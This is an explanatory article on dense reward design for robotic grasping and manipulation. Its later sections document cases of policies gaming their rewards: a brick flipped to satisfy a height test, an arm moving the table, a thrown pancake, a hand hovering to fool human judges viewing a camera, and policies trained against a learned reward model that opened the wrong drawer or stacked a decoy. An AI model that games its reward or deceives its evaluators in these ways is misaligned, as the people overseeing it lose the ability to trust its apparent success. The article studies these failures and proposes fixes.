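# Staged and distance-based dense rewards for robotic grasping and dexterous manipulation

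## What a dense reward for manipulation is made of

Robots can learn to pick up, stack or turn objects by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward. For manipulation, the rule usually adds a term that grows as the gripper nears the object, further terms for touching, gripping and raising it, and a larger one for finishing the task. Engineers call this a dense reward because its value changes at most steps and signals progress well before success. A sparse reward stays constant until the task's success condition holds.

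Dense rewards often get learning started where sparse ones fail. However, training optimises for whatever behaviour earns the most reward under the rule as written, which may differ from the task the designer intended.

### Policies, episodes and returns

The policy is the learned rule, nowadays a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. It acts in episodes, attempts of limited length that each begin from a fresh arrangement of robot and objects. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, for instance, gave a simulated arm 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds, to put one Lego brick on another. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, define as the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

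R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

A success condition is a separate yes-or-no test of whether an episode solved the task. In the simulated hand tasks of *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025), a block passes when its position is within 0.01 units of the target and its rotation is within 0.1 radians. The dense reward for the same task is minus the sum of the distance and the angular error. This reward can rise throughout training without the block ever meeting both tolerances. It also adds a distance to an angle, so their relative weight comes only from the units. At the edge of the tolerances, the angle contributes ten times as much as the distance.

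Two kinds of hardware are common in this work. A parallel-jaw gripper has two fingers that slide towards each other to pinch an object. A multi-fingered hand has several jointed fingers, which give it many more ways to hold or drop an object. Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a hand with 20 degrees of freedom to catch thrown objects in *Catch It All!*. Most of the training takes place in a physics simulator, a program such as MuJoCo or Isaac Gym that computes motion and contact forces in small time steps. The simulator also supplies the exact position of every object, which most of the reward terms below depend on. Popov and colleagues point out that getting these positions on a real robot requires extra instruments.

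### Why a sparse reward often gives nothing to learn from

An untrained policy moves more or less at random. To lift a cube, it has to lower its open fingers to either side of the cube, close them, keep them closed and then move upwards, in that order and within a few seconds. Random motion is unlikely to produce any one of these steps, and fingers that close by chance soon open again. Suppose, for illustration, that one random episode in 100,000 ends with the cube in the air. Under a sparse reward, the other 99,999 all return zero, whether or not the gripper touched the cube, so an algorithm that learns by comparing returns has no differences among them to learn from. *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) describes the same problem, in which no signal directs the agent and it reaches the goal only by chance.

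How much a sparse reward hinders learning depends on the task. Popov and colleagues trained their arm to lift a brick 3 cm with a sparse reward alone. After they raised the number of network updates to 40 per step, the first successful policies appeared at about 2,000 episodes. A sparse reward produced no progress on the full task, which started with both bricks on the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train a pick-and-place policy until they started half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found that putting some of the goal positions on the table was enough. Adding a single term to the reward may not help. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a comparison agent earned rewards for touching the object and still did not learn to grasp it reliably.

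### Distance kernels

The usual remedy starts from the distance d between gripper and object. A distance kernel is a function that turns d into a reward. The table gives four kernels, with d in metres, k = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| Kernel | At 20 cm | At 5 cm | At 1 cm | Gain from 20 to 19 cm | Gain from 2 to 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −d | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 − tanh(kd) | 0.036 | 0.538 | 0.900 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
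| exp(−kd) | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.905 | 0.014 | 0.086 |
| 1/(d + ε) | 4.8 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 0.24 | 16.7 |

The reward gained per centimetre of progress matters more than the reward's value, because learning depends on differences in reward between actions. With −d this gain is the same at every distance, so the kernel gives a dependable signal from far away but a rather weak one at the end, where a centimetre can determine whether the fingers close on the cube or miss it. Since −d is never positive, further steps also lower the total reward, so ending an episode early can raise that total even when the episode ends in failure.

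The kernel 1 − tanh(kd) stays between 0 and 1 and changes mostly within a distance of about 1/k, here 10 cm. Further out it is almost flat, so moving from 50 to 49 cm adds only 0.00002, which exploration noise will easily mask. The exponential has the same range and the same slope at contact but a longer tail, so the same step adds 0.0007. The reciprocal 1/(d + ε) rises steeply to 1/ε, here 100, so near the object the gain from a few millimetres can outweigh every other term in the sum.

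Designers can combine kernels. NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions*, a lesson for its Isaac Lab training software, uses a linear distance penalty with 1 − tanh(d/σ) because, it explains, tanh gives larger gradients close to the target. Those larger gradients depend on σ. With σ = 1 m, the tanh curve is never steeper than the linear one, but with σ = 0.1 m it is ten times as steep at contact. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation* and MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, both documentation for simulated cube lifting, use σ = 0.1 m.

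For a hand with many fingers the designer must also decide which distance to measure. Shukla and colleagues use

exp(−10 · (maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − p_obj‖ − r_obj)),

where pᵢ is the position of finger i, p_obj that of the object and r_obj the object's approximate radius. The farthest finger sets the value, so one finger on the object earns little while the others stay away. They chose this form because it still gives a signal when the object is too small or too irregular for all the fingers to touch at once, and they report that contact-based rewards and simpler distance rewards did worse across their test objects.

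A dense reward can also use the reduction in distance since the previous step, dₜ₋₁ − dₜ. Without discounting, these differences add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so the approach earns a fixed total however long it takes, and standing still earns nothing. The term has to be negative when the gripper retreats, because if a designer clips it at zero, the policy can back away and earn the reward for the same approach again.

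### Contact, stages, gates and success

Distance cannot distinguish a grasp from a near miss, so designers add terms based on yes-or-no tests. The indicator 1[A] equals 1 when condition A holds and 0 otherwise.

- A contact bonus, c · 1[finger touches object], adds a fixed amount c while chosen parts of the gripper or hand touch the object.
- A stage indicator, such as 1[cube is more than 4 cm high], tests whether the episode has reached a phase of the task.
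- A gate multiplies another term by such a test, 1[A] · r, so that r counts only while A holds.
- A success bonus adds a larger amount when the success condition holds, either once or at every step.

The grasp reward of BEHAVIOR, Stanford's simulation benchmark for household robots, combines several of these. It consists of an exponential distance term plus a bonus while the robot holds the named object, minus penalties for collisions and large movements.

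SAPIEN's lifting term has no gate. It grows by 1 for every 2 cm that the cube rises above its resting height, whatever causes the rise. MotrixLab gives lifting a weight of 30, against 1.5 for the approach, but rewards it only when the cube is more than 4 cm high and the gripper is within 5 cm of it. A cube that the arm has knocked into the air therefore stops earning the lifting reward once it is more than 5 cm from the gripper. *Learning Controlled Separation of Small Objects Between Two Fingers* (2026) uses a more specific gate for a robot that holds small pellets between two fingertips and has to drop all but a set number. The reward is a product of two indicators, one for the right number of pellets touching the forefinger and one for all contact points lying on the front of the fingertip. Without the second condition, the policy could have rolled the pellets on top of the fingertips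 or clamped them at the sides.

Success bonuses differ mostly in what happens after the robot succeeds. *AnyBody* (2025), a benchmark that spans many robot bodies, gives a single bonus of 1.0 in its pushing task and then ends the episode. Its reaching task runs for a fixed time so that the arm learns to stay at the target. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) combines a reward for every step inside the target region with a one-time bonus for verified completion.

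### An example: hovering beats lifting

Ending the episode at success can make a sensible-looking reward discourage success. Suppose a policy earns 1 − tanh(10d) at each step of a 90-step task, where d is the gripper's distance from the cube in meters, plus a bonus of 10 for lifting the cube, which ends the episode. A gripper that hovers 2 cm from the cube earns 1 − tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.80 per step, or about 72 over the episode. One that hovers there for 30 steps and then lifts the cube earns about 24 + 10 = 34. A perfect learning algorithm would therefore learn to hover rather than lift. Discounting at 0.99 per step reduces the totals to about 48 and 28, so hovering still earns more.

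Lifting forfeits 60 steps of hovering reward, so the bonus would have to exceed about 48 for lifting to earn more than hovering. More generally, a policy has reason to move to the next stage only if doing so earns more than staying in the current one. The designer could also let the episode continue after the lift and give more reward per step for a raised cube than for a near one. Another option is to change the kernel to −d, so that hovering earns −1.8 in total and hovering for 30 steps before lifting earns 9.4.

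Practitioners run into rewards that rise even though the robot fails the task. In *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who had replaced the arm in a working lift task found that the new arm "could only go close but not pick up". A developer's log on the software company Classmethod's blog records a mean reward of about +0.91 with zero lifting success. The hand reached the bottle from the wrong position and pushed it or knocked it over. Neither report is a controlled experiment, and the forum post does not establish the cause of the failure.

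### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add guidance that provably leaves the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign to each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the task's own reward the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′. Any policy that is optimal with F is also optimal without it, and the reverse, however badly chosen Φ may be.

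Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the paper, gives an example of the kind of failure the theorem rules out. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the reward had been a difference of potentials, the agent would have lost the reward it gained riding towards the goal when it rode away again.

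The reason is a cancellation. Over an episode of T steps the discounted sum of F is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the final potential is zero, the only term left is −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same constant, and the ranking of policies cannot change. Klassen gives the equivalent argument for single actions. In state s, the value of every action falls by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

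In the hovering example, suppose Φ = 1 − tanh(10d), the gripper starts 2 cm from the cube, and γ = 0.99. Each step of hovering then earns (0.99 − 1) × 0.80 = −0.008. The guidance adds up to −0.80 for both the policy that hovers to the end and the one that lifts after 30 steps. The second policy also receives its bonus, worth 7.4 after discounting, so its return is 7.4 higher.

The potential must be zero at the end of an episode for the guarantee to hold. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this requirement for all episodes of finite length, and adds that the potential may change during training without breaking the guarantee. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* call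 this a partial converse because its proof restricts how the environment can move between states. They trace the invariance result to Porteus in 1975.

Most hand-built manipulation rewards do not have this form. SAPIEN, MotrixLab and Shukla and colleagues all use the kernel's value as the reward at every step, whereas the theorem requires its discounted change. The reasons are probably practical. The theorem concerns the policy that training would eventually reach, and *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) observes that real algorithms, with their approximations and exploration heuristics, may not get there in reasonable time. The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial value estimates,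 and that smooth potentials cannot always give a step's shaping reward the right sign. In the hovering example, a gripper 2 cm from the cube receives a negative F if it approaches by less than about 0.8 mm per step, even though it is moving the right way.

Designers also often want the dense reward to change which policy is best. They penalize torque or collisions so that a gentle grasp scores higher than a violent one, and a term that cancels over the episode cannot do that.

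Some recent work on real robots does use the potential-based form. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds it to a binary task reward. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, take Φ from a vision-language model that estimates from camera images how far a task has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also work out what happens if one leaves out γ and rewards the plain increase Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The discounted return then becomes

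−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · (Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …),

which pays the policy for occupying states of high progress. Finishing still scores highest in this sum, so the incentive to stop short should bite mainly when the last move risks losing progress already made. On three real tasks their average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% without the potential-based form, and they report that the robot reached "good-enough" states and stayed there. The guarantee in their system is only as good as the progress estimate, though, because the same estimate also decides when the task counts as done: a score of 0.95 triggers the completion reward.

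## The first staged rewards for grasping and stacking, 2016–2017

The first staged rewards developed from experiments in which a robot arm's reward depended almost entirely on distance. Those experiments mostly left out the problem of picking an object up from a table.

### Distance costs, 2015–2016

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, trained neural networks to turn camera images into motor commands for a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The robot learned to hang a coat hanger on a rack, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, slide the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. Training minimised a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed:

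cost = 0.001 · d² + log(d² + α) + 0.01 · ‖u‖²

Here d is the distance between three points on the gripper and their target positions, α is a constant that keeps the logarithm finite at zero distance, and u is the set of motor commands. The bottle task had another term for turning the wrist.

Levine and colleagues included the quadratic term to bring the gripper in from far away and the logarithm to place it precisely. When α is much smaller than d², each halving of the distance lowers the logarithm by about 1.4, whether the gripper moves from 20 to 10 cm or from 2 to 1 cm. With these weights, the quadratic term is steeper than the logarithm only beyond about 32 units of distance, so the logarithm provides nearly all the guidance close to the target.

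A single distance could describe the whole task because the robot was already holding the hanger, block, hammer or cap when the episode began. During training, its other arm usually held the target, which also gave the learning algorithm the target's position.

Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, taught two real arms to pull a door open with a hook. Apart from a small penalty on large actions, their reward had two terms:

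r = −c₁ · d(hook, handle) + c₂ · (d(closed, open) − d(current, open))

The first term measures the distance from the hook to the handle. The second compares the door's current pose with the open pose, and the offset d(closed, open) makes this term zero when the door is shut. Training on pooled experience from the two arms took about 2.5 hours, and the policy then opened the door in 20 consecutive trials.

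The learning curve temporarily plateaued near zero while the arms put the hook near the handle but left the door shut, a position in which both terms are close to zero. The first term uses the handle's position with the door closed, so pulling the door open also moves the hook away from the point that this term rewards. The second term has to grow faster than the first one falls. The two phases of the task therefore already conflict in this reward, although it has no gates or stage indicators.

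Gu and colleagues also trained a simulated Jaco arm with a three-fingered gripper to grasp a stick and carry it to a target. Their reward was based on the sum of the distances from the hand to the stick, from each fingertip to the stick and from the stick to the target, and it did not check for a grasp. Their neural-network policies reached 100% success within roughly 3,000 to 4,400 episodes on average. However, the stick hung from a string and the hand started beside it, so the policy never had to reach down to a table. The hand also stays close to the stick while carrying it, so reducing the stick's distance to the target hardly increases the other distances.

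### The composite reward for stacking

In the stacking task of Popov and colleagues, both Duplo bricks started on the table. The arm was again a simulated Jaco, with nine joints to control, six in the arm and three in the fingers, and each action set the velocity of all nine. At every step the reward came from the highest row of this table whose condition held:

| Condition | Reward per step | Most it can pay in 150 steps |
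|---|---|---|
| The bricks are stacked | 1.0 | 150 |
| Brick 1 is more than 3 cm above the table | 0.25 + 0.25 · r_carry | 75 |
| The pinch point is inside a box around brick 1 | 0.125 | 18.75 |
| None of these | 0.125 · r_reach | 18.75 |

The pinch point is roughly where the fingertips would meet if the fingers closed. The two smooth terms are

r_reach = 1 − tanh²(w₁ · distance from pinch point to brick 1)

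r_carry = 1 − tanh²(w₂ · distance from brick 1 to its place on top of brick 2).

The reward per step in each stage is at least as high as the maximum in the previous stage, and the episode continues after success, which avoids the problem in the hovering example. These values also make the returns easy to interpret. Popov and colleagues treat a mean return above 100 as a sign that a policy reliably stacks. Carrying alone yields a return of at most 75, so no policy can reach 100 without stacking. An episode that reaches 100 must have the bricks stacked within its first 100 steps.

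Unlike the plain 1 − tanh(kd), the squared tanh is flat at zero distance and steepest at about 0.66/w. With w = 10 per metre, for example, covering the last centimetre raises the reward by only 0.01, against 0.10 for the plain version. This does no harm in reaching, where the box test takes over. In stacking, the guidance fades just where the bricks need careful alignment, so the policy must rely on the jump in reward from at most 0.5 to 1.0.

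### Four rewards compared

Popov and colleagues tested how much of this structure the task needed by training agents with four rewards, each building on the one before. They trained ten agents per condition, each from a different random initial network, and repeated the comparison with some episodes starting with the brick already in the gripper.

| Reward | Both bricks always start on the table | Some episodes start with a brick in the gripper |
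|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1.0 for stacking | No progress | No progress |
| Grasp shaping: adds 0.25 for a raised brick | Learns to grasp, very slowly | Some agents solve the full task |
| Reach and grasp shaping: adds 0.125 near the brick | Grasps much sooner but gets no further | Better than from the table alone |
| Full composite: adds both smooth terms | Solves the full task | Solves it faster and more reliably |

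The third reward gave agents four times as much per step for stacking as for holding a raised brick, but no additional reward for progress between the two stages. A policy that moved a raised brick to within a centimetre of its place earned the same 0.25 as one that held it anywhere else, so agents had to discover both carrying and placing by chance.

The full composite in the last row adds the smooth approach term and the smooth carrying term together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The carrying term probably mattered more, since agents could already grasp without either. The experiment also does not test whether 0.125 and 0.25 were good choices.

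With the full composite, the agents learned the task in fewer than 10 million steps, which would take 16 robots less than 10 hours. Popov and colleagues then ran trained policies from 1,000 random starts on each task:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Grasp a brick from the table | 99.2% |
| Stack a brick that starts in the gripper | 98.2% |
| Grasp and stack | 95.5% |

If grasping and stacking failed independently at the first two rates, the combined task would succeed about 97.4% of the time. The actual success rate is a little lower, perhaps because some successful grasps leave the brick badly placed for stacking, or because the combined task has to fit into the same 7.5 seconds.

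All of this took place in simulation. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), a real Sawyer arm learned to stack Lego blocks in less than two hours, but it held the block from the start. The stacking reward still needed a shaping term.

### Changing where episodes start

A designer can also keep the reward sparse and make success easier to reach, for example by starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. This was not enough for agents to learn the full task with a sparse reward, even though they had learned to stack a held brick with one when that was their only task. The likely obstacle is the long series of actions needed to get the brick from the table into the gripper, during which agents received no reward.

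Popov and colleagues closed that gap by starting episodes at random points along complete solutions. For each episode, they drew a random number between one and the number of steps the task usually takes. They ran a controller that could already do the task for that many steps, then the learning agent took over. Some episodes began with the brick just above its target, where even clumsy movements sometimes succeed. Once the agent had learned that such positions lead to reward, it only had to reach one of them when it started slightly earlier, and so on back to starts with the brick on the table.

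With these starts, every agent learned the full task from the sparse reward alone within 1 million steps. That is less than an hour on 16 robots, and about a tenth of the bound for the full composite reward without special starts. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, and test episodes lasted the usual 150.

The two figures leave out different parts of the work. The special starts required a controller that could already stack bricks, and somebody had to train it first. Popov and colleagues suggest that a human demonstrator could replace this controller on a real robot. The learner needs only the states the demonstrator reaches and does not have to copy the actions. The designer still needs some other source of guidance for a task that nobody can yet demonstrate.

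### Three rewards that went wrong

Popov and colleagues arrived at the composite reward after several failed attempts. They name three of these failures in one sentence and show them in a video, so the steps and numbers below are partly a reconstruction.

The grasp reward can teach the agent a grip that is unsuitable for stacking, because it depends on the brick's height and not on how the fingers hold it. The agent receives the same 0.25 per step whether the brick is level, hangs at an angle or has a finger across its underside. It keeps the first grip it finds that works, and when it later tries to stack, the finger or the tilt gets in the way. To change its grip, the arm would have to put the brick down, lose the grasp reward for a while and risk not getting the brick back. The smooth carrying term does not help either, because it measures the distance between two points, not the brick's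 tilt.

In another version, the grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began, so the agent kept holding the brick. For example, if the lower brick is 2 cm tall and the reward uses the height of the upper brick's underside, the arm has to lower the upper brick from above 3 cm to 2 cm to stack it. The agent loses the grasp reward as soon as the underside drops below 3 cm, and receives the stacking reward only when the brick is in place.

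Suppose 40 steps remain, lowering and aligning the brick takes 10 of them, and the reward is grasp shaping without discounting.

| Choice | Next 10 steps | Last 30 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep holding the brick | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Lower it and succeed | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Lower it and drop it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Successful stacking gives three times as much reward as holding. An agent whose attempts succeed 5% of the time averages 1.5 by trying to stack and 10 by holding on. Trying gives more reward only if the agent succeeds more than a third of the time, and it cannot get that good without practice. A perfect learner would finish the task here, unlike in the hovering example, but the dip in reward makes stacking hard to discover. With 13 or fewer steps left in an episode, the dip also makes holding more rewarding than stacking, even for an agent that never drops the brick.

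A designer can remove this dip by making the two tests overlap, for instance by lowering the height threshold so that a brick still counts as raised when it reaches its place. The overlap does no harm in the composite reward, which checks for a stacked brick first.

The third agent turned the brick over because the grasp reward measured the height of the wrong point on it. The designer chooses which point on an object the simulator reports. Suppose the brick is 6 cm long and the point lies at one end. While the brick lies flat, the point is near the table. If a finger tips the brick up so that this end is on top, the point rises to about 6 cm, well past the 3 cm threshold. The agent then collects 0.25 per step without gripping the brick, which is still standing on the table.

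This is a case of specification gaming, and [later designers met others like it](#) in grasping tasks.

### When a raised brick counts as a held one

In their reward table, Popov and colleagues write that a brick height of 3 cm above the tabletop "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". The grasp stage depends on this assumption because its formula tests only height, with no term for contact or finger position.

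The flipped brick shows one way the assumption can fail. Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point would exclude this case, because a tipped brick still touches the table, but it would not exclude a brick knocked into the air or balanced on the back of the fingers. How often these failures occur depends on the gripper, the object and the simulator's physics, so a height test that works for one arm and brick may fail for another.

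The test for a stacked brick has a similar gap. It checks whether the centre of brick 1 lies inside a small box above brick 2, but not whether brick 1 is tilted or the fingers have let go. If the box is large enough, an arm can receive the full 1.0 per step while still holding the brick in place.

These gaps also limit what we can conclude from the success rates. The grasping task used the same condition for success as for the sparse reward, a brick raised above the table, so raising the brick without grasping it would have counted towards the 99.2%. Viewers can check some of the behaviour in the video, but the percentage counts firm and lucky grips alike. Later designers began to test for contact between the fingers and the object as well.

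## Documented cases of policies gaming grasping rewards, 2015–2026

The flipped brick of Popov and colleagues became a standard example mainly through Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) merged several lists of such failures into one and asked readers to send her more. Her list concentrates on behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", so an arm that simply grasps badly does not qualify. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) used the brick as their main example in *Specification gaming*, an article on DeepMind's website, and said the list held around 60 cases. They argued that a slight mistake in a reward matters more as algorithms improve, because a weaker algorithm may never find the loophole.

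Entries in the list give a line or so each to the intended goal, the behaviour and the goal the designer actually specified. This makes the cases easy to repeat in talks and articles, but such short entries leave out how many training runs showed the behaviour and whether anyone fixed the reward and tried again. Some of the well-known grasping cases have much more evidence than others.

### Unplanned ways of moving an object

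The oldest case involves an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning. In 2015 Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which tries many controllers and keeps the best one for each kind of outcome, to find controllers that would move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment they disabled the arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, which should have left clumsy pushing as the only way to move the box.

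*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes how a robot arm pushed a box towards its own base, drew its gripper in, and then swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart and left the box firmly between them, so the arm could carry it to a wide range of positions.

The search favoured variety in where the box ended up, and the experimenters had assumed that a disabled gripper could not hold anything. Whether a real gripper would give way like this depends on how stiff its fingers and drive are. The retelling includes a sequence of pictures but no success rate or fix. Whether the result was a failure is debatable, since the box did reach the new positions.

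*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* pairs it with a 1996 case from Moriarty and Miikkulainen, in which a change to a simulator accidentally switched off a robot arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow around to turn the whole robot. The researchers noticed that evolution was taking five times as long as before, and found the bug after watching the arm move.

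OpenAI's *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced FetchPush, a task in which a simulated arm has to move a box to a target on a table with its fingers locked so that it cannot grasp. In a 2018 bug report on GitHub, a user named Chopra described training the arm with hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the place the box reached as if it had been the goal. The arm got the box to the target by moving the table.

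The reward in this task is sparse and depends only on the position of the box. According to Farama Foundation's *Push*, the task's current documentation, the goal and the box's position are both spatial coordinates. The arm can therefore earn the reward by moving the table with the box on it instead of sliding the box across the table. A dense distance reward would have the same flaw, because moving the table can also bring the box closer to the goal. A designer could fix the table to the floor, or measure the positions of the box and the target relative to the table. The case comes from one user's first-hand report, with no count of how often the arm moved the table.

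### Throwing instead of holding

The pancake case also dates from 2018 and comes from a small project in the Unity game engine. The robot held a frying pan, and its reward grew the longer the pancake stayed off the floor. The designer wanted the robot to keep the pancake in the pan, but it learned to throw the pancake.

A rough calculation shows why the robot threw the pancake. If the pan is 1 m above the floor, a pancake that slides off lands after about 0.45 seconds, while one thrown 2 m above the pan lands after about 1.4 seconds. For a robot that cannot yet balance a pancake, throwing it therefore roughly triples the time before it lands, and with it the reward. Keeping the pancake in the pan to the end would yield even more reward, but throwing was an easier improvement to find. Giving reward only while the pancake touches the pan would remove the incentive to throw it. The evidence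 is again a developer's anecdote and a video.

There is a controlled comparison for a similar behaviour, though it tells us less than one might hope. Kang, Baek and Lee (2025), in *Scoop-and-Toss*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to pick up a 4 cm cube with a scoop on one leg and toss it into a tray on its back. Apart from penalties for jerky or forceful movement and a bonus of 100 for landing the cube in the tray, the reward was

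r = 30 · h · exp(−4d),

where h is the cube's height and d its distance from the centre of the tray. The exponential works as a soft gate on height. A cube 0.89 m up and 1 m from the tray earns about 0.5 per step with it and 26.7 without it.

The robot loaded the cube in 98% of trials with the full reward, but never did so after Kang and colleagues removed the exponential and retrained it. It tossed the cube only once, when it failed to scoop it and instead hit it with the edge of the scoop, sending it 0.89 m into the air. Kang and colleagues attribute this to optimising height without regard for proximity.

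That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a single throw. The training schedule also makes the result harder to interpret. It moved the cube further from the scoop only once the robot was loading it reliably, so a robot that never loaded the cube never practised at longer range. Without the exponential distance factor, the policy got near the cube in only 20% of trials. The ablation shows that the robot needed this factor to learn the task, but it gives little evidence that the policy had settled on flinging.

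Removing the loading bonus instead gives slightly better evidence that a height reward can draw a policy away from the intended task. The policy trained without the bonus tossed the cube in 14% of trials and loaded it in 11%. Its successful tosses reached 1.07 m, compared with 0.76 m under the full reward. All of these results come from simulation.

### Human judges and a hidden ball

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward with a model trained to predict people's choices between short video clips of a simulated robot. In one grasping task, the robot learned to hover its hand between the camera and the ball. This looked like a grasp from the camera's position, so the people comparing clips approved.

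The judges saw only a flat image and could not tell from it how far the hand was from the ball. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the method that year that it had added thick white lines to the scene to help people gauge depth. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can also correct a reward model once someone has noticed the trick. The account is first-hand and there is an animation of the behavior, but there is again no figure for how often it happened or how many judges it misled.

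### Opening the wrong drawer

Some newer reward models score a robot from camera images and a written instruction, without a human judge during training. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a robot policy trains against such a score, using the simulator's record of every object to check what the robot had done. This is the best documented of these cases.

In the first task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. Training began from a policy learned from demonstrations. This initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 episodes.

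| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success, points | Change in wrong-object failures, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned reward model | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| How far the right drawer opened, from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points either side of each estimate. Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs, and three further runs per reward showed the same pattern. The runs with the simulator's reward used the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, so the difference comes from the learned reward.

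It also carried over to a real Franka arm, where the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on the simulator's measure in 10.0%. Training with Robometer also raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, so the success rate alone would not have shown the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

### Why success and failure rose together

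Robometer's average score here was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, so it did not rate the wrong drawer above the right one. The average over all attempts was 0.32 because most failures hardly moved anything.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. In the ideal case, an attempt that had probability p₀ and earns score r ends up with a probability proportional to

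p₀ · exp(r/β),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the overall average. It does not have to beat success.

For example, suppose β = 1 and every attempt scored the average for its outcome, which is about 0.18 for the other failures. Success would then rise from 17% to 23% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%, while the other failures would fall from 69% to 58%. Real training can also create new behaviour, so the formula is only a first approximation.

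The usual accuracy test misses this. Take one success and one failure at random, and Robometer gives the success the higher score about 85% of the time. If the failure is a wrong-object one, that falls to 54%, barely better than a coin toss. The first figure looks good because only 72 of the starting policy's 424 failures involved the wrong drawer:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every score fell close to zero. The problem was therefore that the scores depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named.

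### Stacking the wrong cube

The second task was to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore takes the place of stacking the red cube, so it matters which of the two scores higher. Luo and colleagues made predictions for three arrangements before any training.

With the red target cube in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, because it scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. In three training runs, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. Swapping the cubes put the target in the higher-scoring position, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. They also fell to zero in a third arrangement, where training mixed nearly red and blue decoys and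 the combined scores were higher for the target's position. All three results matched the predictions. Training on true success removed decoy stacks in every arrangement.

This suggests a test that consists of running the starting policy once, sorting its attempts by outcome, and comparing the scores. The test needed only 120 to 512 attempts and gave the correct result in all nine studies, seven of which were predicted before training. However, attempts can be sorted by the wrong-object outcome only if someone has already thought of that outcome.

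### Re-rendering, and why a simpler rule failed

The repair removes the credit for moving objects the instruction does not name. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the simulator's state at each of the eight moments shown in Robometer's input images. They returned the unnamed objects to their starting positions, re-rendered the images and had Robometer score them. In the new images, a robot that had stacked the decoy appeared to have stacked nothing.

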